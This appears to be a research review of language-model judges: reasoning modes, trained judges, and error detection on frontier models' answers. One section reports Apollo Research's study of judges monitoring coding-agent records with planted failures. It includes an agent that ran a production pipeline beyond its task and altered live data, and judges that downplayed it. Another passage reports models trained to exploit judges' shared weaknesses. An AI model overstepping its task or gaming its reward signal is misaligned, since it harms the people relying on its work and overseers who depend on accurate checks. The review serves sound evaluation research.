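To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to run the same model with its thinking mode on and off, or at several levels of effort, as Tan and colleagues did with o3-mini.

Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not always stop it from reasoning. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge for a short explanation before its verdict even with reasoning off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, reports that models keep thinking when told not to. Comparing judges with reasoning on and off may therefore understate how much reasoning helps them.

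### Gains in small judges

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the answer pairs in RewardBench, with and without thinking. They showed every pair in both orders and used the same instructions in both modes. Thinking raised average accuracy across four categories from 52% to 62% in the smallest model, from 68% to 78% in the middle one and from 79% to 90% in the largest.

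The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking judges with better prompts. The table shows the results for the largest model and how much compute each prompt used relative to the plain prompt.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and coding | Average | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95% | 60% | 84% | 77% | 79% | 1.0 |
| Several runs combined | 96% | 62% | 84% | 78% | 80% | 3.0 |
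| Seven worked examples | 94% | 69% | 92% | 79% | 84% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93% | 69% | 95% | 79% | 84% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95% | 70% | 90% | 86% | 85% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96% | 79% | 88% | 96% | 90% | 1.8 |

Jayarao and colleagues emphasise the alternative to thinking that used the most computing. The seven examples took more than four times as much computing as thinking and gained less than half as much. A rubric gained about as much as the examples with a sixth of the computing. A reference answer gained six points with less computing than thinking, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write the answer first. On safety, where the judge has to apply a detailed policy, the rubric beat thinking by almost eight points. The researchers gave these aids only to non-thinking judges, so their results don't show how well a judge would do with both thinking and an aid.

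They also counted the pairs that the largest model judged correctly only with thinking or only without it. These counts give the share of the non-thinking judge's errors that thinking corrected and the share of its correct verdicts that thinking made wrong.

| Category | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 56% | 2% |
| Hard chat | 57% | 7% |
| Safety | 39% | 3% |
| Maths and coding | 90% | 2% |

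Some of these changes are probably noise, because a judge's verdict can vary from run to run, but the 90% in maths and coding stands out. The non-thinking judge evidently could have found most of those errors but did not do the necessary work before answering.

With thinking on, the smallest model gained 19 points in maths and coding but still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety. Between 4% and 7% of its verdicts in those last two categories were unreadable. If these were counted as errors, the model was right on almost exactly half of the readable verdicts, the rate expected from guessing.

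Thinking also helped in languages other than English. On a sample of RewardBench pairs in 23 languages, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 76% to 84%.

Zhang and colleagues compared judging with and without thinking in Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and its successor. They too found the largest gains in maths and coding. On knowledge and safety, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one of their comparisons, thinking raised overall accuracy by 8 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5 in the 4-billion and 6 in the 8-billion.

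The judges in that comparison used 6 to 19 times as many tokens with thinking on. This increase looks much larger than the one Jayarao and colleagues report, probably because the two teams count different things. Zhang and colleagues count the text the judge generates, while Jayarao and colleagues count all computation, including reading the prompt.

Using reasoning only where it helps could save money, but the judges could not identify those cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to reason about a pair, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained a separate small model to decide when the judge should reason. On pairs similar to the small model's training data, this approach matched or beat the accuracy of reasoning about every pair, at about half the cost.

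### Failures planted in coding sessions

The strongest models gained much less in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 16 judge models on records of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. It took real sessions from its own work and a public dataset, and used a language model to insert failures into them. It then filtered out records that looked implausible, leaving 2,904.

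The failures were of five types: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and broader safety or security problems. Each judge read the whole record and rated the severity of one type of failure from 1 to 10. The judge was told which type to look for, but not what Apollo had inserted or where.

Every judge scored the same records with thinking off and with thinking set to high. Apollo measured how closely each judge's ranking of the records matched the reference ranking (rank correlation) and how far its scores were from the reference scores on average.

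Thinking produced significant gains in rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.09, mostly in small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which had correlations of 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 with thinking off. The correlation for Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, rose by only 0.012, to 0.90, and its scores moved an average of 0.12 points closer to the reference. GPT-5.5's scores moved 0.05 points closer, but its ranking did not clearly improve, and thinking added about $0.10 per record. Most of the other strong models showed no clear change. Thinking could not be turned off completely in two Gemini models, so the test may understate their gains.

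Apollo suggests its output format explains the small gains. Every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale, which may have provided most of the benefit of thinking. The judges typically first stated a score 60% to 80% of the way through their output, after writing most of the rationale. Longer rationales were not associated with better scores, so Apollo thinks the structure matters more than the length.

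Subramanian's JudgeBench results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.6 gained almost nine points from reasoning when it otherwise had to give its verdict without writing anything first. But the tasks also differ, because a judge can often settle a JudgeBench pair by solving the problem, while a severity score depends on how much weight the judge gives to what it finds. Apollo would have to run the same judges without the rationale to test the explanation directly.

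Noise in the reference scores could also hide improvements in the best judges. Apollo produced these scores with several language models, which knew about the inserted failure and reviewed each other's work. The researchers adjusted the process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases, but they warn that a judge does well by agreeing with this process, whether or not it is right. The rank correlation between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.93, higher than between any judge and the reference scores. If mistakes in the reference scores cause some of the remaining disagreement, better reasoning won't remove that part.

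The study also does not report detection or false alarm rates. A judge that noticed every failure but misjudged how serious they were would still score badly.

This happened in some records even with thinking on. In one, an agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests. It also ran a full production pipeline, which cost money and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

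Apollo found that Claude models often discounted violations in this way, especially when the work seemed local or internal. GPT models sometimes overstated severity instead. When an agent saved a website token that is public by design, GPT-5.5 rated the severity at 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano at 8, against a reference score of 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations at all.

Accuracy also varied with the type of failure. Nearly every judge was most accurate on unauthorised deletions, and most were least accurate on ignored instructions.

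Adding a second model helped more reliably than running the same one again. Averaging Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These figures are optimistic because Apollo picked the best combinations using the same records. Averaging repeated runs of the largest models helped little, because it removes random variation but not a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. Claude models tended to make similar errors to one another, as did GPT models, but Gemini models showed no such pattern.

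Thinking was therefore better value for some judges than for others. Apollo recommends Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on as a cheap judge, at $0.04 per record. Among the more expensive options, it recommends Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, at $0.19, or Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, at $0.42.

### Flaws planted in experiment designs

Extra reasoning still helps strong models when the error is subtle and the judge has to work out its consequences. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals from published machine learning papers. One proposal in each pair describes the original experiment. In the other, a language model has introduced one flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival or letting test data leak into training. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes only 2% of it.

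The judge sees each pair of designs in both orders and has to choose the sounder one both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the rest.

On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of several models. Every model's accuracy rose as it generated more text, but the gains shrank at higher settings. Extra reasoning did not make up for a weaker model, since Claude Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the other models at their best. Settings with the same name are not comparable across models. At "low" effort, Gemini and GPT models generated roughly ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7.

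Many errors remained even though the judge could identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which a model chose the sound design in one order but not the other. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the reasoning behind the correct choice. In 85.5% of cases, that reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered.

Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its cases but chose the sound design in both orders for only 43% of all pairs. It could explain a flaw when it read the designs in one order, then overlook or excuse the same flaw when the order was reversed. The judges sometimes dismissed the flaw as standard practice or accepted the flawed proposal's own justification for it.

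On 896 harder pairs of designs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. An operator usually can't give such hints, but both models also improved when given separate reviews of the two designs, with the criticisms sorted by severity. These reviews did not reveal that anyone had planted a flaw.

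Comparing pairs is easier than ordinary reviewing because the judge can see where the two designs differ. When the models scored each proposal alone, their accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than when they compared the two proposals, averaged over both orders. Claude Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%.

Part of the levelling-off at high effort may come from the test. Ebadian and colleagues estimated, from a sample checked by people with graduate training in machine learning, that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. A perfect judge that had to guess on the other 14% would score around 90%. Of the checked pairs that three strong models all failed, only 66% were valid.

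### Where the returns level off

A reference solution can reduce a judge's need for longer reasoning. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a correct proof alongside each olympiad proof to grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84% of 200 proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, however, benefited greatly from more reasoning even with a reference.

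More reasoning effort also does little when the right verdict is unclear. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that accuracy on one classification task was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at default effort. Most cases were easy, which left little room to improve. But extra effort did not help on the ambiguous cases either, where the judges were right only about 64% of the time.

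Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on the kind of check. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), more thinking helped the same models identify wrong steps in logical and scientific arguments but gave poor results on analogies, which the paper attributes to overthinking. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a small amount of thinking lowered every model's F1 score at recognising malicious prompts.

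To notice that something is missing from a text, a judge needs a list of what to look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from medical notes summarising consultations. Eight judge designs scored the damaged note below the complete one in only 50% to 63% of cases, compared with 79% to 94% when the researchers had added or altered something. Rewording the prompt and taking repeated votes did not produce useful detection. A prompt that made the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note caught 36.9% of the faulty notes, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

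Extra reasoning thus helps a judge catch the most errors when it has the evidence and ability to check an answer but would otherwise give its verdict without checking. Such cases are common in maths and coding, especially for small models. Once the judge has made the check, whether in a thinking mode or in a written explanation, more reasoning is less likely to help, because the judge may lack a fact or may already have found the error and judged it unimportant.

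## Training judges to reason

A thinking mode makes a model reason about any task. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Judges trained this way in 2025 generally beat the models they started from, but part of the gain came from judging more consistently and from practice on the kinds of questions in the tests.

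### How the training works

Training a judge requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 such pairs without human raters. For 5,000 maths problems, they paired a good answer with one that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real chat users, they had a language model alter the request and answer the altered version. They used that answer as the worse one in the pair because it responds to something the user did not ask.

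The judge then reads the request and both answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this several times for the same pair. A program compares each verdict with the known winner and gives 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns these rewards into "advantages":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

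Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question asks for 15% of 80, and one answer gives 12 and the other gives 15. The judge makes four attempts with the answers in each order.

| Attempt | Correct answer shown first | Correct answer shown second | Reward for each verdict | Reward only if both are right |
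|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Right | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In attempt 2, the judge picked whichever answer came first. If each verdict earns its own reward, the first verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.6, so training reinforces it. If the judge earns a reward only for being right in both orders, attempt 2 has an advantage of −1, and training discourages both verdicts.

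When every attempt at a pair earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The judge therefore learns only from pairs it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

The program checks the verdict but not the reasoning, so a judge that rejects the wrong answer for a bad reason still earns the full reward. The reward also depends only on which answer the judge ranks higher. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their judge to score answers one at a time, and rewarded it whenever the better answer got the higher score. A judge that gave 9 to a correct answer and 8 to a faulty one would earn the full reward in training, but would pass both answers if the pass mark were 7.

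### Four recipes

J1 uses the procedure above with few additions. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges. The models learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the responses, typically in about 500 tokens.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score two answers from 1 to 10, with a higher reward the closer it comes to GPT-4's reference scores. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 4, a judge that gives 9 and 4 gets 3.8 points: 1 for the correct format, 2 for ranking the answers correctly, 0.6 because its scores differ from GPT-4's by no more than two points in total, and 0.2 because the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. A judge that gives 4 and 8 gets −0.5. Adding a reward for longer reasoning made the judge worse.

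In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to imitate other models' reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for about 8,700 pairs. About a quarter of it led to the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 was given the right verdict for those cases and rewrote the reasoning. The trained judge first identifies the type of task. It solves maths, coding and other reasoning problems itself before evaluating the answers, and for conversation it writes a weighted list of criteria. In 8,000 of the training pairs, one answer is working code and the other is a version with deliberate bugs.

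*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a model that can write and run short programs while it judges. During training, a correct verdict receives a reward of 1 if the output follows the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. On safety and general chat questions, the judge receives the full reward only if it runs no code.

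One example in the TIR-Judge paper asks for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge ran a program that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second was not entirely in capitals. The untrained model counted without a program, got 23 and 20, and chose the second response.

The table compares three of the judges with their base models and with a general model not specially trained for judging. Each row uses figures from a single paper because scoring rules differ between papers. PPE Correctness is a large collection of correctness pairs.

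| Judge and base model | Test | Base model | After training | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 3.1 8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 32.3% | 42.0% | DeepSeek-R1: 68.9% |
| J1, Llama 3.3 70B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% | DeepSeek-R1: 68.9% |
| J1, Llama 3.3 70B | PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% | DeepSeek-R1: 76.5% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 32B | RewardBench, maths and coding | 86.3% | 95.2% | GPT-4o: 88.1% |
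| TIR-Judge, Qwen3 8B | PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 75.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 74.8% |
| TIR-Judge, Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench | 67.5% | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 75.4% |

Every judge scored higher than its base model, by 4.5 to 11.4 points. Whether it also beat a general model depended largely on which one it was compared with. RM-R1 scored higher than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length by default, but J1 scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that does.

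The table omits JudgeLRM because the paper tested how often the model agrees with human and GPT-4 preferences, not whether it picks correct answers. On the human-labelled PandaLM test, the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 score rose from 60% to 75%, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

### How much of the gain is better checking

On JudgeBench, much of J1's gain came from judging more consistently when the order of the two answers was swapped. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by almost ten points when it had to be right in both orders, but its average accuracy across the two orders rose only from about 55% to 57%. For the version that scores each answer separately, much of the gain came from fewer ties. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.7%, while the share of pairs to which it gave equal scores fell from 26.9% to 8.0%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy rose only from 59.8% to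 61.7%.

These gains in consistency are therefore weak evidence that the judge finds more errors. The larger J1 model's seven-point gain on PPE Correctness is better evidence of improved checking, because it was measured with each pair shown in only one order.

TIR-Judge's gains varied widely across the five parts of PPE Correctness:

| Type of question | Qwen3 8B | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4% | 80.8% |
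| Competition maths | 80.2% | 94.0% |
| Programming | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 58.5% |

The judge improved most on tasks where it could count or calculate, and hardly at all on graduate-level science. The improvement seems to come from better checking, because running a program replaces an unreliable step with an exact one. Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without code, and it did worse on reasoning and instruction following. Letting the untrained model run code barely changed its accuracy on PPE Correctness and lowered it on JudgeBench, so the judge needed training to benefit from the tool.

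Some of the gain may still come from practice on similar material. The training data included instructions that a program can check, like those in the part where TIR-Judge gained 22 points. On IFBench, which also has many instructions that no program can check, it gained less than 8 points. The base model also had its thinking mode switched off. Zhang and colleagues found that switching on thinking in a model of this size added 6 points, so training may not explain the whole difference.

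The measured benefit of training a judge to reason depends on the test, so a single test can mislead. Chen and colleagues compared their reasoning judge, RM-R1, with one trained from the same base model on the same data to give verdicts without reasoning. RM-R1 scored 91.4% on RewardBench, against 90.9% for the other judge, but it led by 4 points on RM-Bench and 7 on RMB.

JudgeLRM did much worse outside its own tests. The RM-R1 paper ran it on RewardBench, where it scored 75.2%, well below GPT-4o's 86.7%. Its success on PandaLM is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges other material.

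Training data can also teach a judge to ignore the content of the answers. RM-R1 reports that in about 30% of a popular dataset, every losing answer contained a particular formatting marker and no winning answer did. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker. RM-R1 removed the pairs, but any judge trained on the full dataset may have learned the shortcut.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

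A trained judge has to grade answers from models that did not exist when its developers collected the training pairs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose as a result. The researchers trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths problems and exam questions. They trained the judges on GPT-4o's explanations, either to imitate those that led to the right verdict or to prefer them to those that led to the wrong one. The study did not include judges trained with reinforcement learning.

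The researchers split the answering models into an older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges trained on the older models' answers had 0.9 to 6.2 points lower swap-consistent accuracy on the newer models' answers.

Unfamiliarity explains the drop in accuracy on newer answers better than difficulty does, because judges trained on the newer answers mostly did worse on the older ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked about as well as starting again.

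The judges lost more accuracy on unseen questions. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to maths problems from the training set with their accuracy on new answers to other problems from the same collection. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most. The judges had probably learned something about the solutions to the training problems, which helped them judge answers to those problems but not to others. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate how many errors it will catch in use.

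### Judges that train other models

Supplying rewards tests a judge harder than a fixed benchmark does, because training keeps changing the model's answers in ways that raise their scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a teacher to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained on the teacher's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

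The researchers then used each judge to train other small models and had the teacher score the results. In the agreement figures below, 100 means perfect agreement with the teacher.

| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's final scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with the teacher's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
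| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the teacher | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the teacher | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the teacher on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether it would work in training. The judge with rubrics agreed most closely, yet the models it trained eventually received nearly full scores from it but low scores from the teacher. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this divergence but did not prevent it. Among the judges that learned from the teacher's reasoning, those that reasoned at greater length produced models that scored higher with the teacher.

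However, the high-scoring models had learned to exploit weaknesses that the small judges shared with the teacher and with GPT-4.1, instead of giving better answers. Learning from the teacher's reasoning had made the small judges imitate the teacher more closely, including by missing the same problems.

### What special training adds to models that already reason

General models now already have most of the skills these recipes teach. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with a version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama that had learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but had no training as a judge. On PPE Correctness, where each pair was judged in one order, general reasoning alone raised accuracy from 65.7% to 71.1%, and J1 reached 72.9%. On JudgeBench, where the judge had to be right in both orders, the general reasoning model scored 46.0% and J1 scored 60.0%. Much of the advantage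 of judge training again came from giving the same verdict in both orders.

Training also teaches a judge to apply a chosen standard. In a pairwise version of their experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with the teacher. Before training, agreement was 79.8% with thinking mode off and 85.0% with it on. Training raised these figures to 90.0% and 94.8%, so the model gained almost ten points even when it was already reasoning. This is useful when an operator wants to enforce a particular policy, but the judge will also learn any mistakes in the labels.

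The strongest general models of 2026 are much better than the specialised judges of 2025 at finding errors in answers with a checkable result. The best two models in Subramanian's tests scored 93% and 95% on JudgeBench, while J1 and TIR-Judge scored between 42% and 72%, a gap too large for differences in scoring rules to explain. Special training may still help with some kinds of material. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, trained a judge for reasoning over long texts and report that it consistently beat judges that answer in a single turn.

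The other reason to train a small judge is cost. A judge used in training has to grade every attempt the model makes, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run their small reasoning judges as to train the models being graded. A large general model may be too expensive to use at that volume, even if it would catch more errors.

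## Hard problems and errors written by strong models

Both judge models and the models they grade have improved. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes are harder to detect. A judge's detection rate can therefore fall even if the judge has not changed. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by having 15 models grade one another's answers.

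### Fifteen models as writers and judges

The problems came from 12 public test sets, which supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions that test knowledge, and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the share of attempts that were correct, averaged over the models, so a high score means an easy problem.

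Each model then judged a sample of answers from all 15 writers, including itself. The sample had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers where possible. The judge had no reference answer and explained its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer.

Judges accepted more correct answers as problems got easier, partly because they often compare responses with their own answer, which is more often wrong on hard problems. The rate at which they detected errors showed no clear trend with difficulty. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour and he must pick one of them. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections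 contained a mistake of this kind in its own working.

The writer's strength mainly affected how judges treated wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures cover only problems that every writer got wrong at least once, so the stronger writer was not simply failing on different problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same decline in all three subjects.

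A better writer may therefore leave almost as many undetected errors as a worse one. Suppose one writer gets 40% of problems wrong and another gets 15% wrong. With detection rates of 68% for the first and 17% for the second, the judge would accept about 13 wrong answers per 100 problems from the first writer and about 12 from the second.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the kind of error. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. These surface-level errors became rarer as the models writing the answers got stronger.

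On one probability problem, Qwen2.5-72B as judge caught an error by Llama 3.1 8B but missed one by GPT-4o. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 26/36. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the case it had just called odd among the even ones and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its solution was otherwise consistent, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it.

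Wrong answer keys may explain part of the decline. If a key is wrong, correct answers count as errors, and the problem is likely to pass the filter that requires a wrong answer from every writer. Strong writers give the correct answer more often, so judges that accept their answers are more often scored as having missed an error.

### When a better solver is a better judge

Across all problems, models that solved more also judged better, as earlier studies had found. But the link depended on difficulty. These approximate figures are for mathematics:

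| Difficulty score | Solver accuracy of two judges | Their balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2 to 0.3) | 40% and 60% | 0.70 for both |
| Medium (0.4 to 0.5) | 50% and 80% | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| Easy (0.9 to 1.0) | Nearly 100% for both | 0.10 apart |

On hard problems, judging levelled off because even the best models could not solve the problems reliably. On medium problems, models that were better at solving were also steadily better at judging. On easy problems, strong models solved almost everything, so their solving accuracy no longer showed which of them could spot a subtle mistake in someone else's answer.

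On the hardest reasoning problems, some judges did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain this using three-option questions. If a judge gets the answer wrong and compares every response with its own answer, it rejects all the correct responses and accepts about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

Switching to a stronger judge therefore helps only on some material. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers. On maths answers written by the strongest model, neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Filtering helped more with weaker models' answers. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering by GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the better-scoring 27-billion-parameter version from 10.3 points to 2.5.

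An appendix reports that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, when reasoning at greater length in thinking mode, detected more errors as problems got easier, unlike the other judges. But their detection rates still fell as the models writing the solutions got stronger. Detection rates also fell this way with a 235-billion-parameter judge, and when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first or to check each step.

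### Planted errors and natural errors

These results matter for how much we can trust tests that use planted errors. A planted error is often a local edit. If someone changes a number in the fifth line of a correct solution, the sixth line may still use the old number, and a judge can notice the mismatch without following the argument. When a model makes its own mistake, it usually builds the rest of the solution on it, so the later lines agree with the error.

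In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) directly compared planted errors with errors made by models. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended either in a planted error or in an error made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

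On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of the planted errors but 20% of the natural ones. The Qwen model also recognised fewer natural errors than planted ones, with its rate falling from 94% to 8% on Sudoku but only from 100% to 78% on multiplication.

The planted errors in multiplication were realistic. For each of 100 natural errors, the researchers generated 10,000 planted ones at the same step, and these included an exact copy of the natural error in 95% to 99% of cases. So the models had trained on very similar errors, but in random places. Natural errors occur where the model is prone to make them, so the wrong step may look right to the same model when it checks its work. The size of the drop may differ for a large judge that grades another model, because these were very small models checking errors like their own.

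Planted errors let researchers choose the type and severity of a mistake, and they need not be crude. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, altered correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad so that each lost a chosen number of marks. If a fundamental step was flawed, the solution also lost marks for the parts that depended on it. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions, and their agreement was 0.76 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count more. None of the 20 judge models reached that level.

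### Detection rates on frontier models' proofs

Hard2Verify, the test by Pandit and colleagues, contains only natural errors made by some of the strongest models of 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound. Only 42 solutions had no wrong steps.

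| Judge | Single steps: detection / false alarms | Whole solutions: detection / false alarms | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% / 6% | 94% / 14% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% / 12% | 91% / 19% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% / 5% | 80% / 12% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 52% / 3% | 70% / 2% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 3% | 59% / 2% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% / 2% | 20% / 2% | 12% |
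| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% / 2% | 16% / 2% | 1% |

The weaker judges failed by accepting nearly everything. The figures for whole solutions are higher because a judge rejects a solution if it marks any step wrong, and the flawed solutions had about five wrong steps on average. A judge could miss most of these errors, or object to a correct step instead, and still get credit for rejecting the solution. Even GPT-5 identified the first wrong step in fewer than two-thirds of the flawed solutions.

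The share of errors a judge caught also depended on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught the largest share in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions. Some errors were gaps in the argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and the open judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

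Mittal and Arike also tested two of these judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on solutions in which they had planted one wrong step. Judging whole solutions, GPT-4.1 caught 89% of the flawed ones in that test but 20% in Hard2Verify, while o4-mini caught 94% and 70%. Both raised far fewer false alarms in Hard2Verify. As a result, o4-mini's balanced accuracy was higher there (0.84 versus 0.77), but GPT-4.1's was still lower (0.59 versus 0.67). The two tests also used different problems and prompts, so the type of error may not be the only cause of these differences. Even so, a high detection rate on planted errors does not guarantee a high one on a strong model's own mistakes.

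More reasoning effort helped on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues scored judges by the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of correct steps accepted, which is low if either is low. The score for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at low effort to 75 at high effort.

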